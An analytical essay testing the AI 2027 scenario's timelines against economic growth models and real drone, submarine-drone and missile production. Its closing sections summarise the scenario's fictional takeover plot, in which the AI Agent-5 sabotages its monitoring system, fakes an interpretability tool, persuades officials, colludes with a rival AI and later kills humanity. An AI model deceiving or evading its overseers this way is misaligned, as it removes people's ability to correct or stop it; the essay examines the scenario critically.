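If investors put in 13% of output, roughly the share America now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, 130 times less, it doubles in about twelve. The trillions from Wall Street in AI 2027 would therefore give the zones a head start of a few years but would not change how quickly they grow afterward.

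If robots and AI could do all human work by mid-2028, American energy production would, by Binder's figures, double in late 2030 at the earliest and more likely around mid-2032. The mid-2028 assumption favors the scenario, since few of the robots exist by then. In AI 2027, humanity is extinct before either doubling date. But the zones could double much sooner than the country because they start small and can buy machinery from an economy many times their size. Binder also assumes no new technology, while superintelligence in the scenario produces designs generations ahead.

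### Could the zones fill the ocean?

In AI 2027, the robot economy fills its zones and "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030, about 14 months after the zones first produce a million robots a month. If the robot economy doubled every year, it would grow by a factor of 2^(14/12), or about 2.2, in that time.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also write that economic growth in their story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32. That would shorten today's twenty-year doubling time to 7.6 months, and the robot economy would grow 3.6-fold in the 14 months.

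If the zones had built three million robots by the end of 2028 and production then grew at one of these rates, there would be 25 to 31 million robots in early 2030, about a tenth of the number of cars and trucks in the United States. If all of them worked at sea, spread over 1% of the ocean's roughly 361 million square kilometres, there would be one for every 12 to 15 hectares.

The zones might fill the ocean with floating solar farms, since solar panels could take up much more room than robots or factories. But panels over 1% of the ocean would generate more than 30 times as much electricity as the world does now. To reach that output by growing 3.6-fold in those 14 months, the zones would need to be producing more than nine times the world's current supply at the end of 2028, within a year of their founding.

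The next table shows how quickly the zones would have to double to cover part of the ocean in 14 months, depending on their starting size.

| Area at the end of 2028 | Doubling time to fill 1% of the ocean | Doubling time to fill 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km², about the size of Hong Kong | 36 days | 28 days |
| 10,000 km², about the size of Los Angeles County | 50 days | 36 days |
| 100,000 km², about the size of South Korea | 82 days | 50 days |

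Ordinary factories could hardly grow this fast. The equation for construction delays implies that if factories took two months to build and doubled every 50 days, each would have to produce its own value in new factories every month. The engineered alga could easily grow this fast. Starting from a single cell, it would cover the ocean after about 85 doublings, which would take six weeks. But it would grow four orders of magnitude faster than today's economy, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their story depicts growth only 1.5 orders of magnitude faster.

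The text leaves some room for faster growth, since trade and better technology would both shorten the doubling time, and the figure of 1.5 orders of magnitude is approximate. But doubling every 50 days would be almost 150 times faster than today's pace, which would mean the estimate was too low by a factor of more than four.

Changing the date is the easier way to reconcile the scenario's growth rates with the world it describes. If the zones covered 10,000 square kilometres at the end of 2028 and doubled every 7.6 months, they would fill 1% of the ocean in 2034 and 10% in 2036. If they doubled every year, they would reach 1% in 2037 and 10% in 2040. The growth rates are defensible, but they don't produce the world the scenario describes in early 2030.

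### Why economists expect so much less

Most economists would consider even the slower of these rates absurd. They usually forecast yearly growth, so the table converts their forecasts into doubling times.

| Forecast or model | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, current expectations to 2050 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Economists, if AI advances rapidly | 3.5% | 20 years |
| GATE with extra obstacles, 40% of tasks automated | 12% | 6 years |
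| GATE's default settings, 30% of tasks automated | 20% | 4 years |
| Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| AI 2027, zones without trade | 100% | 1 year |
| AI 2027, 1.5 orders of magnitude above today | 200% | 7.6 months |

The rows cover different economies. The economists forecast American GDP, GATE and Davidson deal with the world economy, and AI 2027's one-year figure is only for the zones. But these differences don't come close to explaining a thirtyfold gap.

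*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) made the main case for very fast growth. For most of the last 10,000 years, growth accelerated because a richer world supported more people, who produced more and had more ideas, which made the world richer still. In the past 150 years, people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth in the leading economies became steady. If AI can replace workers, a richer world can again increase its labour supply, by building more AI. Davidson, who later co-wrote Forethought's note, found explosive growth this century plausible. The summary published by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also called stagnation highly plausible, because ideas are getting harder to find.

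Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of AI and separated two effects. AI can let capital "self-replicate" by doing the work of production and "self-improve" by doing research. The doubling times above rely almost entirely on self-replication, so pointing out that research is getting harder does not answer Binder.

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, raised a stronger objection. He wrote that the better technologies get, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do", as quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*. In a model of these "weak links" by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*.

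Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) identifies the two numbers that matter most in that model. About 2% of tasks move from people to machines each year, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. An elasticity of zero would mean that tasks had to come in fixed proportions, like wheels and engines. At 0.2 they can replace one another only slightly. Suppose that all tasks are equally important and machines can do a share m of them in unlimited amounts, while every worker stays in the same job. Output then rises by a factor of

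(1 / (1 − m))^0.25

If machines do half of all tasks, output rises by only 19%. If they do 95%, it still only doubles.

The result is very different if workers can move between tasks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that if people must still do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 can switch to it. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, which would take more than four years at one doubling a year. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. Bayesian Investor likewise argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer depend on human labour.

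Retraining people takes time, especially for jobs that depend on the tacit knowledge Timothy B. Lee worries about. But Binder is right that many weak links in the wider economy have little to do with factories, so a robot economy can double without automating the work of nurses, judges or babysitters.

Epoch AI tried to include some of these obstacles in *GATE* (2025), a model of investment in AI, the automation of work and the resulting growth. In the model, expanding computing power or other capital quickly costs extra. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how easily it produced rapid growth, more than 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. They then added underinvestment in research, nervous investors and workers who couldn't change jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and became explosive around full automation.

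GATE has already failed some checks against the real world. Potlogea and Ho consider its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also puts the right level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. GATE doesn't model the robots that would have to do manual work, so it can't test AI 2027's buildout. Potlogea and Ho recommend moderate confidence and find near-certainty on either side hard to justify.

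The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 14% chance to a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year. For 2050, they put an 80% chance on growth between 1% and 7%.

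An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles every twenty years, the pace Kokotajlo and colleagues give for the modern economy without superintelligence. The economists' reasons included the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and the years needed to build power plants and robot factories. Some also noted that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to expect 3.5% growth in 2050, twenty years after robots can do nearly all industrial work.

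The economists' employment forecasts suggest a deeper disagreement. In the rapid scenario, they expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. They therefore expect people to remain essential to production even when robots outperform them. Whether AI replaces workers or only assists them can affect growth substantially. In simulations from RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, AI agents that act as workers add an average of 3.8 percentage points more to yearly growth than AI that people use only as a tool.

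Some of the gap comes from the two sides measuring different things. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. If robots made a hundred times as many machines, the price of each machine would collapse, and machines' share of GDP might shrink even as factories spread. A country's arsenal could therefore grow much faster than its GDP.

The two sides are also answering different questions. The economists forecast what will happen, including the effects of wars, regulation and hesitation, while Binder calculates how fast physical production could grow once machines can do all the work. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair and also applies to AI 2027's doubling times.

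Even economists who take explosive growth seriously may not expect it this soon. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* compares its most extreme scenario with AI 2027, yet GDP in the paper's scenario is only 32% higher by 2030.

### A slowdown that doubles the economy every year

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI 2027 team's July 2026 follow-up, keeps the fast growth but removes the race. The AI Futures Project recommends this scenario, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI stops improving around 2035, when it matches the best human experts at almost everything. Countries also let robot and computer production grow by at most a factor of four each year, which still allows it to double every six months.

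According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, American output nevertheless grows by just over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. At that rate, it doubles about every 14 months. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quoted a footnote in which world GDP rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months on average.

The team expects yearly doubling even without superintelligence, from AI at the level of human experts, as long as there are enough robots. Binder's results support this, because he assumes no inventions beyond those needed to replace human workers. The doubling time is therefore less speculative than the conversion of car factories in a few months, which depends on superintelligent managers.

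But 80% a year is fast growth for an economy under restraint. Binder calculates the same rate for an economy that runs its factories at emergency capacity and reinvests everything. In Plan A, Americans also receive a dividend of $45,000 each in 2032. When Binder allows for consumption, growth at emergency capacity falls to about 38% a year. New technology, which his calculation leaves out, could make up the difference.

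The reviewer largely endorses the plan but guesses that output would grow 30% to 60% a year, even under restrictions weaker than the authors want. At that rate, output would double every 18 to 32 months. One reason for the guess is the limit on robots, which the reviewer expects to slow growth significantly. The United States would be allowed only 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one more would cost about $200,000. The reviewer expects permits to cost even more if robots are as useful as the plan assumes.

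## Making and fielding new weapons

A robot economy could build weapons as well as more robots. But before a weapon is useful, someone must design, test and produce it, build up a stockpile, connect it to the rest of the armed forces and train people to use it. AI 2027's race ending allows roughly six to eighteen months for all this. American commanders back the buildup during 2028, and in 2029 both countries are "bristling with new weapons". The slowdown ending is faster. The special economic zones are making drones and missiles by May 2028, three months after the two governments announce the zones.

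The weapons belong to four classes:

- small drones, including the insect-sized and bird-sized ones and attack drones that fly without a radio link
- undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines
- new intercontinental missiles and interceptors
- software for military command, intelligence and spying

The 2029 chapter mentions only the insects, birds, missiles and interceptors. The other weapons come from a footnote about what Agent-5 offers the American military in 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues give a quantity only for the undersea drones. They write that the United States might need "a few thousand", but never that it has built them.

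The table gives the main limit on each stage. As with factories, superintelligence would help most with the thinking, which here means design.

| Stage | Small drones | Undersea drones | Missiles and interceptors | Command software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Thinking | Thinking | Thinking | Thinking |
| Testing | Short flights, many a day | Long trials at sea | Expensive launches, few a year | Simulations, then exercises |
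| Production | Motors, batteries, chips | Batteries, sensors, boatyards | Rocket motors, guidance parts | Computing power |
| Stockpiling | Months | Years at present rates | Years at present rates | None needed |
| Integration | Military approval, transport | Ports, naval procedures | Launch sites, radars, safety checks | Access to secret networks |
| Training | Weeks for pilots | Months for support crews | Months for crews | Officers learning when to trust it |

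### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has expanded weapons production faster than any country did in the 1940s. Its main product is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that costs $300 to $400 and is steered by a pilot wearing a video headset. Ukrainian companies made 3,000 to 5,000 of them in 2022 and about three million in 2025, according to Just Security. Output grew by an average of eight- to tenfold a year.

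Estimates for drones of all kinds are less consistent:

| Year | Drones | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 | StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group |
| 2024 | 1.7 million | StateWatch |
| 2025 | Over 4 million | Defence ministry |
| 2026 | 5–6 million | Independent analysts' forecast |
| 2026 | Over 7 million | Defence ministry's plan |
| 2026 | 10 million a year | President Zelensky, in July |

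StateWatch's total for 2022 is lower than the estimate for FPV drones alone because it leaves out drones that charities, military units and city councils ordered (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025). The ministry's figures come from *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026), the analysts' forecast from TechRadar, and Zelensky's number from *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Whichever forecast is right, growth has slowed a great deal since the early years. Production rose about 2.4-fold in 2025, and the analysts expect it to rise by a quarter to a half in 2026.

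A shortage of money explains part of the slowdown. In January 2026 Ukraine could make more than eight million FPV drones a year, according to *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026). That was well over twice what it had made the year before. A deputy defence minister told NATO lawmakers that the country could make 20 million military drones a year if its allies paid for them. As more money arrived in 2026, the ministry's purchasing agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). Despite the headline, this figure covers one agency's deliveries, not national production. AI 2027's factories have trillions of dollars behind them, so they wouldn't face this shortage.

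New companies let Ukraine make drones without waiting for large factories. Founders registered 41 new aircraft companies in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, almost all because of drones, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre. The government also approved 413 new models in the first half of 2026, more than two a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026). That speed is good evidence for AI 2027's assumption that a government in a hurry can remove most of the paperwork.

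Epoch AI estimates a much lower growth rate for the world as a whole. Its figures show yearly growth in FPV production rising from 1.11-fold before the war to 1.32-fold after it began, a rate that doubles output every two and a half years. Growth in American and European artillery shell production went from almost nothing to 1.7-fold a year, which doubles output every 16 months. Shell production may have grown faster than world drone production because the drone total probably includes many drones that companies were already making elsewhere, whereas Ukraine started with almost no drone industry.

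The world's slower growth rate wouldn't prevent a large drone buildup in 2028, because production was already about 16 million drones of all types in 2025. Epoch considers 100 to 200 million a year achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027, even with people running the factories. An AI that organised suppliers somewhat better than people might bring part of that growth forward to 2029.

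None of this applies directly to the insect-sized drones. Armies already use scouting drones about the size of a small bird, but insect-sized flying machines have mostly stayed in laboratories. Nobody has a factory for them or a supply of their parts. They have more in common with Tesla's robot than with a racing drone that a Ukrainian workshop can assemble from parts bought online.

### The Pentagon's two attempts

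The United States has had more money than Ukraine but much worse results. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous drones within two years. By the deadline it had fielded only hundreds, according to a Congressional Research Service finding cited by Responsible Statecraft. At a Brookings event, the programme's former director mentioned "thousands more on contract" (DefenseScoop, 2025). Supporters argue that Replicator still changed how the Pentagon buys new technology (The Washington Times, 2025). That may be true, but the scenario in AI 2027 depends on the drones being fielded.

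Drone Dominance, the programme that followed, was meant to be faster. The Pentagon holds a series of contests called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly competing drones. It then orders drones from the makers of the best ones. The Pentagon originally planned to buy about 340,000 drones over two years for $1 billion, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The first 30,000 were due between February and July 2026.

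The first contest ended in March. By 25 August, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's order tracker, or 60%, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The contracts required delivery of all of them within four and a half months. Only three of the eleven companies had finished, and the military hadn't yet formally accepted one of those three companies' drones. But the fastest, Neros, delivered its 2,400 drones by early July, about four months after the contest.

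The drones themselves improved quickly. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% flew 10 km. In the second, held in August, all 11 models in the long-distance test flew 15 km, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners and more than 200,000 across the programme by 2027. If people can make this much progress between two contests in the same year, design is already one of the quicker parts of the process, so superintelligence would save less time by speeding it up.

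A shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts probably caused the late deliveries. Ukraine and Russia can build millions of drones partly because they buy cheap parts from China, which American law forbids the military to use. The government is trying to create a domestic supply, for example by lending $800 million to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama company that will make parts. The Army is also setting up drone factories in depots that used to make tank parts and shells (Judson 2025, *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part*).

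AI 2027's special economic zones could waive the ban on Chinese drone parts, which would help immediately if China kept selling them, but in the scenario the United States is arming against China. China would start with most of the world's drone parts, and the United States would have to build its own supply before it could match Ukraine's output. The United States received fewer than 3,000 drones a month through the Drone Dominance program between March and August, while Ukraine made over 300,000 a month in 2025.

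### Larger drones

Production slows sharply as drones get bigger. In April 2024 the US Air Force chose two companies to build uncrewed jets that would fly alongside its fighters. The first flew in August 2025, only 16 months later. But the Air Force does not expect to have 500 of them until 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

Drones that could follow submarines would probably have to be large too, since they would need to stay at sea for long periods. The US Navy ordered its large undersea drone, the Orca, from Boeing in 2019 and expected the first by the end of 2020. It received a test vehicle in December 2023. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had already found the programme at least three years late. Australia moved faster with Ghost Shark, which it began developing with the American company Anduril in 2022.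 The first prototype was ready two years later, and in 2025 Australia ordered dozens for delivery over five years.

"A few thousand" is perhaps a hundred times as many as Australia ordered. The United States isn't close to a few thousand either. US forces in the Middle East received just over 100 surface and undersea vessels in 2026, compared with more than 24,000 systems for stopping drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

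Crewed submarines are a harsher comparison, but they show that extra spending may raise output very little when skilled workers and suppliers are scarce. The US Navy wants two Virginia-class attack submarines a year. It has spent billions of dollars on shipyards and their suppliers, yet the Congressional Research Service puts production since 2022 at only 1.1 to 1.2 a year. Undersea drones need no crew or reactor, so ordinary factories could make many of their parts. In the slowdown ending, the Pentagon also gets priority access to the new robots, which could ease the shortage of welders. Industry might then be able to build thousands of undersea drones in a few years, but AI 2027 includes no existing production line to convert, and the navy would still have to test at sea whether the drones could find a submarine.

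### Missiles and interceptors

Production of even simple munitions can be slow to expand. The United States made about 14,000 large artillery shells a month in early 2022 and about 40,000 in mid-2025. The Army had planned to reach 100,000 by October 2025. A shell is little more than a steel case with explosive inside, but the country had closed its last TNT plant in the 1980s and had to get TNT elsewhere.

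Interceptors are far more complicated than shells. Lockheed Martin, which makes the most advanced missile for the Patriot air defence system, delivered about 620 in 2025. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with the Pentagon to increase production to 2,000 a year over seven years. At that rate, production would double about every four years, for a missile that already exists and that several governments urgently want.

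Ukraine has shown that a cheaper interceptor is sometimes enough. By early 2026 its companies were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, as Just Security reports, and in February these made 70% of the shootdowns of Russian Shahed attack drones around Kyiv. They can catch a Shahed because it is slow, but they couldn't stop an intercontinental missile, which arrives at several kilometres a second.

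A defence against such missiles also needs a lot of testing. Suppose an interceptor works with probability r and every test is independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

rⁿ

To be 95% confident that the success rate r is at least 0.9, a tester needs 29 successes in a row, because 0.9ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 29. If one test fails, the tester needs 46 tests in total. Even at one launch a week, 29 tests take almost seven months, and 46 take almost eleven. The United States has attempted only about 20 intercepts with its main defence against intercontinental missiles since 1999, and little more than half of them succeeded.

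Superintelligence could reduce the number of test launches by simulating most of them, if commanders trusted the simulation. A rich country could also launch several missiles a week. But an interceptor has to work against the enemy's newest missile, and in AI 2027 both sides design missiles that are harder to stop, so testers would have to guess how the enemy's missile would behave.

The current American programme for intercontinental missiles is slow. The Air Force signed the main development contract for Sentinel, its next land-based missile, in September 2020 and expects to field the first in the early 2030s. A Pentagon review in 2024 attributed most of the programme's cost increase to silos and launch centres rather than the missile. China has built silos much faster. The Pentagon says China probably finished at least 300 silos across three new fields in 2022, about two years after work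 began on the first field.

The Cold War also offers better precedents for AI 2027 than Sentinel does. The Air Force got approval to develop Minuteman, its first solid-fuel intercontinental missile, in February 1958 and put the first ones on alert in October 1962. The Navy authorised Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, in December 1956, and a submarine carrying 16 of them left on patrol in November 1960. To save time, the Navy had added a missile section to the middle of an attack submarine already under construction. Engineers using slide rules and early computers took less than five years to field each missile.

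### Command software

Only the fourth class of weapon, Agent-5 itself, needs no factory. It already exists in the scenario, and a data centre can copy it to every headquarters in minutes. According to AI 2027, it wins every wargame and can also study the intelligence that close to a million Americans now collect and process.

Armed forces have usually adopted software much more slowly than companies could supply it. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it had software working in the Middle East by that December. The broader system that grew out of Maven didn't reach 20,000 users until 2025. Officers had to get access to secret data, connect old networks and decide how far to rely on the results. AI could do much of the technical work in days, but people would still have to give it permission.

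Kokotajlo and colleagues deal with this by having Agent-5 persuade the people. By mid-2028, officials have been talking to it for hours a day for months, and they believe China is about to overtake them. The timing seems plausible, because a government that already uses an AI adviser for most decisions could put it in charge of planning within weeks. It is harder to establish whether the AI would be a better commander than a human, because a wargame reproduces its designers' assumptions about war.

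### How much time AI could save

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI management, waived rules and each country's fear of falling behind to shorten all these programmes. The table takes their fivefold speed-up for factory conversion and applies it to weapons, although they don't claim that it holds for weapons.

| Programme | Actual or planned time | At five times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Neros, contest to full delivery of 2,400 drones | 4 months | Under a month |
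| Ghost Shark, start to first prototype | 2 years | 5 months |
| Polaris, authorisation to first patrol | 47 months | 9 months |
| Minuteman, approval to first missiles on alert | 56 months | 11 months |
| Patriot, from about 600 to 2,000 a year | 7 years | 17 months |
| Sentinel, main contract to first missiles in the field | Over 10 years | Over 2 years |

On these figures, a new intercontinental missile could be ready in 2029 if its builders worked five times as fast as the Minuteman team. But that team already had huge budgets, permission to skip normal procedures and a government frightened by the arms race, so AI would have to supply the whole fivefold gain. By the reasoning of Amdahl's law, that would be possible only if test launches, casting rocket motors and other physical work that can't be shortened had taken less than a fifth of the original 56 months. Sentinel has more delay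 for AI to remove, but its schedule is also much longer.

The two countries could also save time by skipping tests. The United States put its first interceptors for homeland defence into silos in 2004, while it was still testing them. If governments in AI 2027 did the same with missiles and undersea drones, they could display new weapons in 2029 without knowing how well they worked. AI 2027 doesn't specify how many missiles and interceptors exist or what tests they have passed, so its claim is easier to defend if "bristling" means a few hundred hastily built prototypes.

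Cheap attack drones are the most believable weapons in the scenario. Ukraine has already increased production faster than AI 2027 requires, and the main obstacle for the United States would be replacing Chinese parts. Command software could also spread within the scenario's timescale if officials were willing to use it. Insect-sized drones and thousands of undersea drones would require new industries, which might be possible by the early 2030s with extensive help from AI. The most compressed claim is that both countries have new intercontinental missiles, and interceptors able to stop such missiles, about a year after deciding to build them. Even working at five times normal speed, both countries would have little time to find and fix a serious fault.

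### Reacting to weapons that don't exist yet

A country can respond to a weapon long before its rival has built it. In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-5 warns about Chinese weapons, then promises American ones that could resist whatever China can produce within a few months. Because of this forecast, American commanders give Agent-5 a larger role in the armed forces and accept less human control, so the AI benefits from its own forecast.

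In December 2027 of the slowdown ending, two months before either country announces a zone, Chinese leaders consider going to war because they fear that America's advantage in computing power will become impossible to overcome. If a government thinks it can retaliate against a nuclear attack today but might not be able to in two years, it has a reason to act while it still can. It might disperse its missiles, put them on higher alert, demand a treaty or attack first. It might do any of these even if the weapon it fears would actually have taken ten years to build.

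Americans had a similar scare after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Intelligence officials predicted that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. By then, fear of the gap had helped push the United States to accelerate its Polaris and Minuteman programs, which produced hundreds of missiles.

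The slowest weapons to build are often the easiest to check. In 2021, independent researchers found China's new silo fields in commercial satellite images while the silos were still under construction. An American president told that China would have a thousand new missiles by the end of the year could ask to see images of the launch sites. Software and small drones leave much less to photograph, and the president in AI 2027 would probably ask Agent-5 to examine any evidence there was.

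## Which parts of the story survive a slower buildout

In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-5 takes control without using robots. In November and December 2027 it sabotages the system that monitors it, builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts, and spends hours a day talking to almost everyone who has access to it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the plot would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. They date humanity's last plausible chance of control to that December, a year before the special economic zones make a million robots a month.

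Agent-5 then holds back because it values reliability over speed. If it started colonising space a few years late, it would lose only a tiny part of the universe, according to a footnote by Kokotajlo and colleagues, while a premature coup might let people, who still have nuclear weapons, stop it for good. Its successor, Consensus-1, waits for the same reason. The robots therefore affect when the AI can safely attack, but the AI gains its influence before they exist.

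### Control, self-sufficiency and extinction

The race ending combines three claims about the outcome, and they depend on factories to different degrees.

| Claim | Date | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control | December 2027 | Persuasion and hidden misalignment, but no factories |
| AI no longer needs humans | Late 2029 | Robots, mines, power plants and chip factories |
| AI kills humans | Mid-2030 | Biological weapons, and enough factories to manage without people afterwards |

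The killing takes little industry. Consensus-1 releases a dozen pathogens in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones only against the survivors. It needs the factories to keep running afterwards. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that an unaligned superintelligence would want its own industrial base so that it could kill everyone "without the lights going out". Industrial growth is also the motive for the attack. Consensus-1 attacks when people get in the way of its expansion, and it wants their land only because it has filled everywhere else.

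Loss of control is harder to separate from the buildout than it appears in the table. People can still switch Agent-5 off in December 2027, so the claim that they have lost control is a prediction that they won't switch it off in time. If they discovered the plot in 2031 and shut down the data centres, nobody would say that human control had ended in 2027.

### Three and ten times slower

Stretching the timeline means multiplying the time between a scenario's physical events to see which of its causal claims still hold. The table applies this to the scenario's race ending but keeps AI progress on schedule. It counts from January 2028 because the scenario doesn't give the month when the zones are founded, and it places the 2029 weapons in the middle of that year because they have no month either.

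| Physical event | AI 2027 | Three times slower | Ten times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2037 |
| New weapons on both sides | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 | Start of 2043 |
| Overcrowded zones | End of 2029 | End of 2033 | End of 2047 |
| Human extinction | Mid-2030 | Mid-2035 | Start of 2053 |

The threefold stretch is close to what people might manage without superintelligence if they expanded production as fast as American tank and fighter makers did in the 1940s. The tenfold stretch is closer to the slow spread of humanoid robots that Timothy B. Lee expects.

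These delays affect the links in the plot very differently:

| Link in the plot | Three times slower | Ten times slower |
|---|---|---|
| America stays ahead of China | Weakened | Reversed |
| The arms race keeps its momentum | Unchanged | Weakened |
| Elections don't interrupt the AI's rise | Weakened | Weakened |
| Rival developers can't catch up in time | Weakened | Reversed, unless the leader suppresses them |
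| Nobody proves that the AI is misaligned | Weakened | Weakened |
| The public comes to trust the AI | Unchanged | Weakened |
| The American and Chinese AIs make a deal | Unchanged | Weakened |

### America's lead

The American lead in AI 2027 depends on computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expects little change through 2027. A slower industrial buildout wouldn't change that before Agent-5 exists. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put China's best models several months or more behind America's, which fits AI 2027's gap of three to six months. Anthropic is less sure that the gap will last, and in one of its two scenarios for 2028, China overtakes America.

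After 2028, robots and chip factories would matter more, and China already makes nearly all the world's humanoids. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. A buildout that lasted until 2035 would outlast the shorter delay, and one that lasted until 2053 would outlast both. The team also agrees that an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would favour China, though it is discussing later AI rather than slower factories. China's chips and electricity would help the country in either case.

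*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), which AI 2027 co-author Romeo Dean wrote in three days, describes how China might pull ahead. In the scenario, China has 200 million robots in 2032 to America's 40 million, because it can build them for a fifth of the price. If AI then improves slowly, China uses its robots to build chip factories and reaches superintelligence first. If AI improves quickly, America stays ahead but loses control of its AI. Dean now expects slower progress in Chinese chipmaking, so the scenario's dates are probably too early by the author's own estimate.

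Forethought warns that a fast industrial explosion could give the leading nation a decisive economic and military advantage. Suppose two countries start with equal industries that double every T months, and one starts L months earlier. The leader's industry is then larger by a factor of

2^(L/T)

In the race ending, China's AI is three months behind. If industry doubled every year, a three-month head start would make America's robot economy 19% larger than China's. The advantage would be 6% if doubling took three years and less than 2% if it took ten. America would have to double its robot economy every 27 days to turn a three-month head start into a tenfold advantage. Forethought thinks doubling times of days or weeks may eventually be possible, so its warning could apply to a later stage of the explosion. Until then, the size of each country's existing industry would matter more than a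 few months' head start, unless the leader's AI also made its industry grow faster.

In AI 2027's race ending, it hardly matters to humans which country is ahead, since both countries' AIs are misaligned. It matters much more in the hopeful slowdown ending, where America's aligned AI, Safer-4, negotiates with China's misaligned DeepCent-2 and gets most of the resources in space because America is more powerful. If China outbuilt America during a longer buildout, DeepCent-2 could demand a larger share, making this ending worse for humans.

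### The arms race and the AIs' deal

Slow factories wouldn't prevent the arms race in AI 2027, because it starts with fear of future weapons. The Cold War arms race lasted about four decades, so a threefold delay probably wouldn't stop this one. A tenfold delay might, because commanders who heard in 2028 that China was building terrifying new weapons would still be waiting to see them in the early 2040s, and might begin to doubt the AI that had warned them.

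A slower arms race could be more dangerous. Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that superintelligence, like nuclear weapons, could let the first country to get it win outright. If turning it into an arsenal took ten years, the other country would have ten years in which a strike on data centres or factories might still work.

The two AIs have less reason to change course. In the race ending, they agree in 2028 to support each other against humans, before either country has its new weapons. Their later treaty also depends on hardware, because both countries have to replace their AI chips with ones that run only Consensus-1. In the slowdown ending, this takes several months. If it took six months, stretching the timeline threefold would make it a year and a half, and stretching it tenfold would make it five years.

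Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that cheating becomes risky once countries have started replacing their chips with treaty-bound ones. A country that broke the treaty after replacing 30% of its chips would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as its rival. But very few treaty-bound chips would be in place at the beginning to resist a cheat, and a slower replacement would make that period longer. If China's industry were also catching up, its AI might prefer to wait and negotiate better terms.

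### Elections, rivals and trust

Only one presidential election falls between December 2027 and extinction in mid-2030, and the race ending doesn't mention it. Making that period three times longer would add another presidential election and two midterms. Making it ten times longer would bring the total to seven presidential elections and six midterms. Each election would give voters a chance to remove officials whom Agent-5 had won over, but their replacements would also be offered Agent-5 as an adviser.

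In the slowdown ending, public opinion quickly turns in favour of AI. The Vice President trails badly in March 2028 but leads by five points in September, after the government releases more information and makes peace with China. None of this requires many robots, so a slower buildout alone wouldn't make voters hostile.

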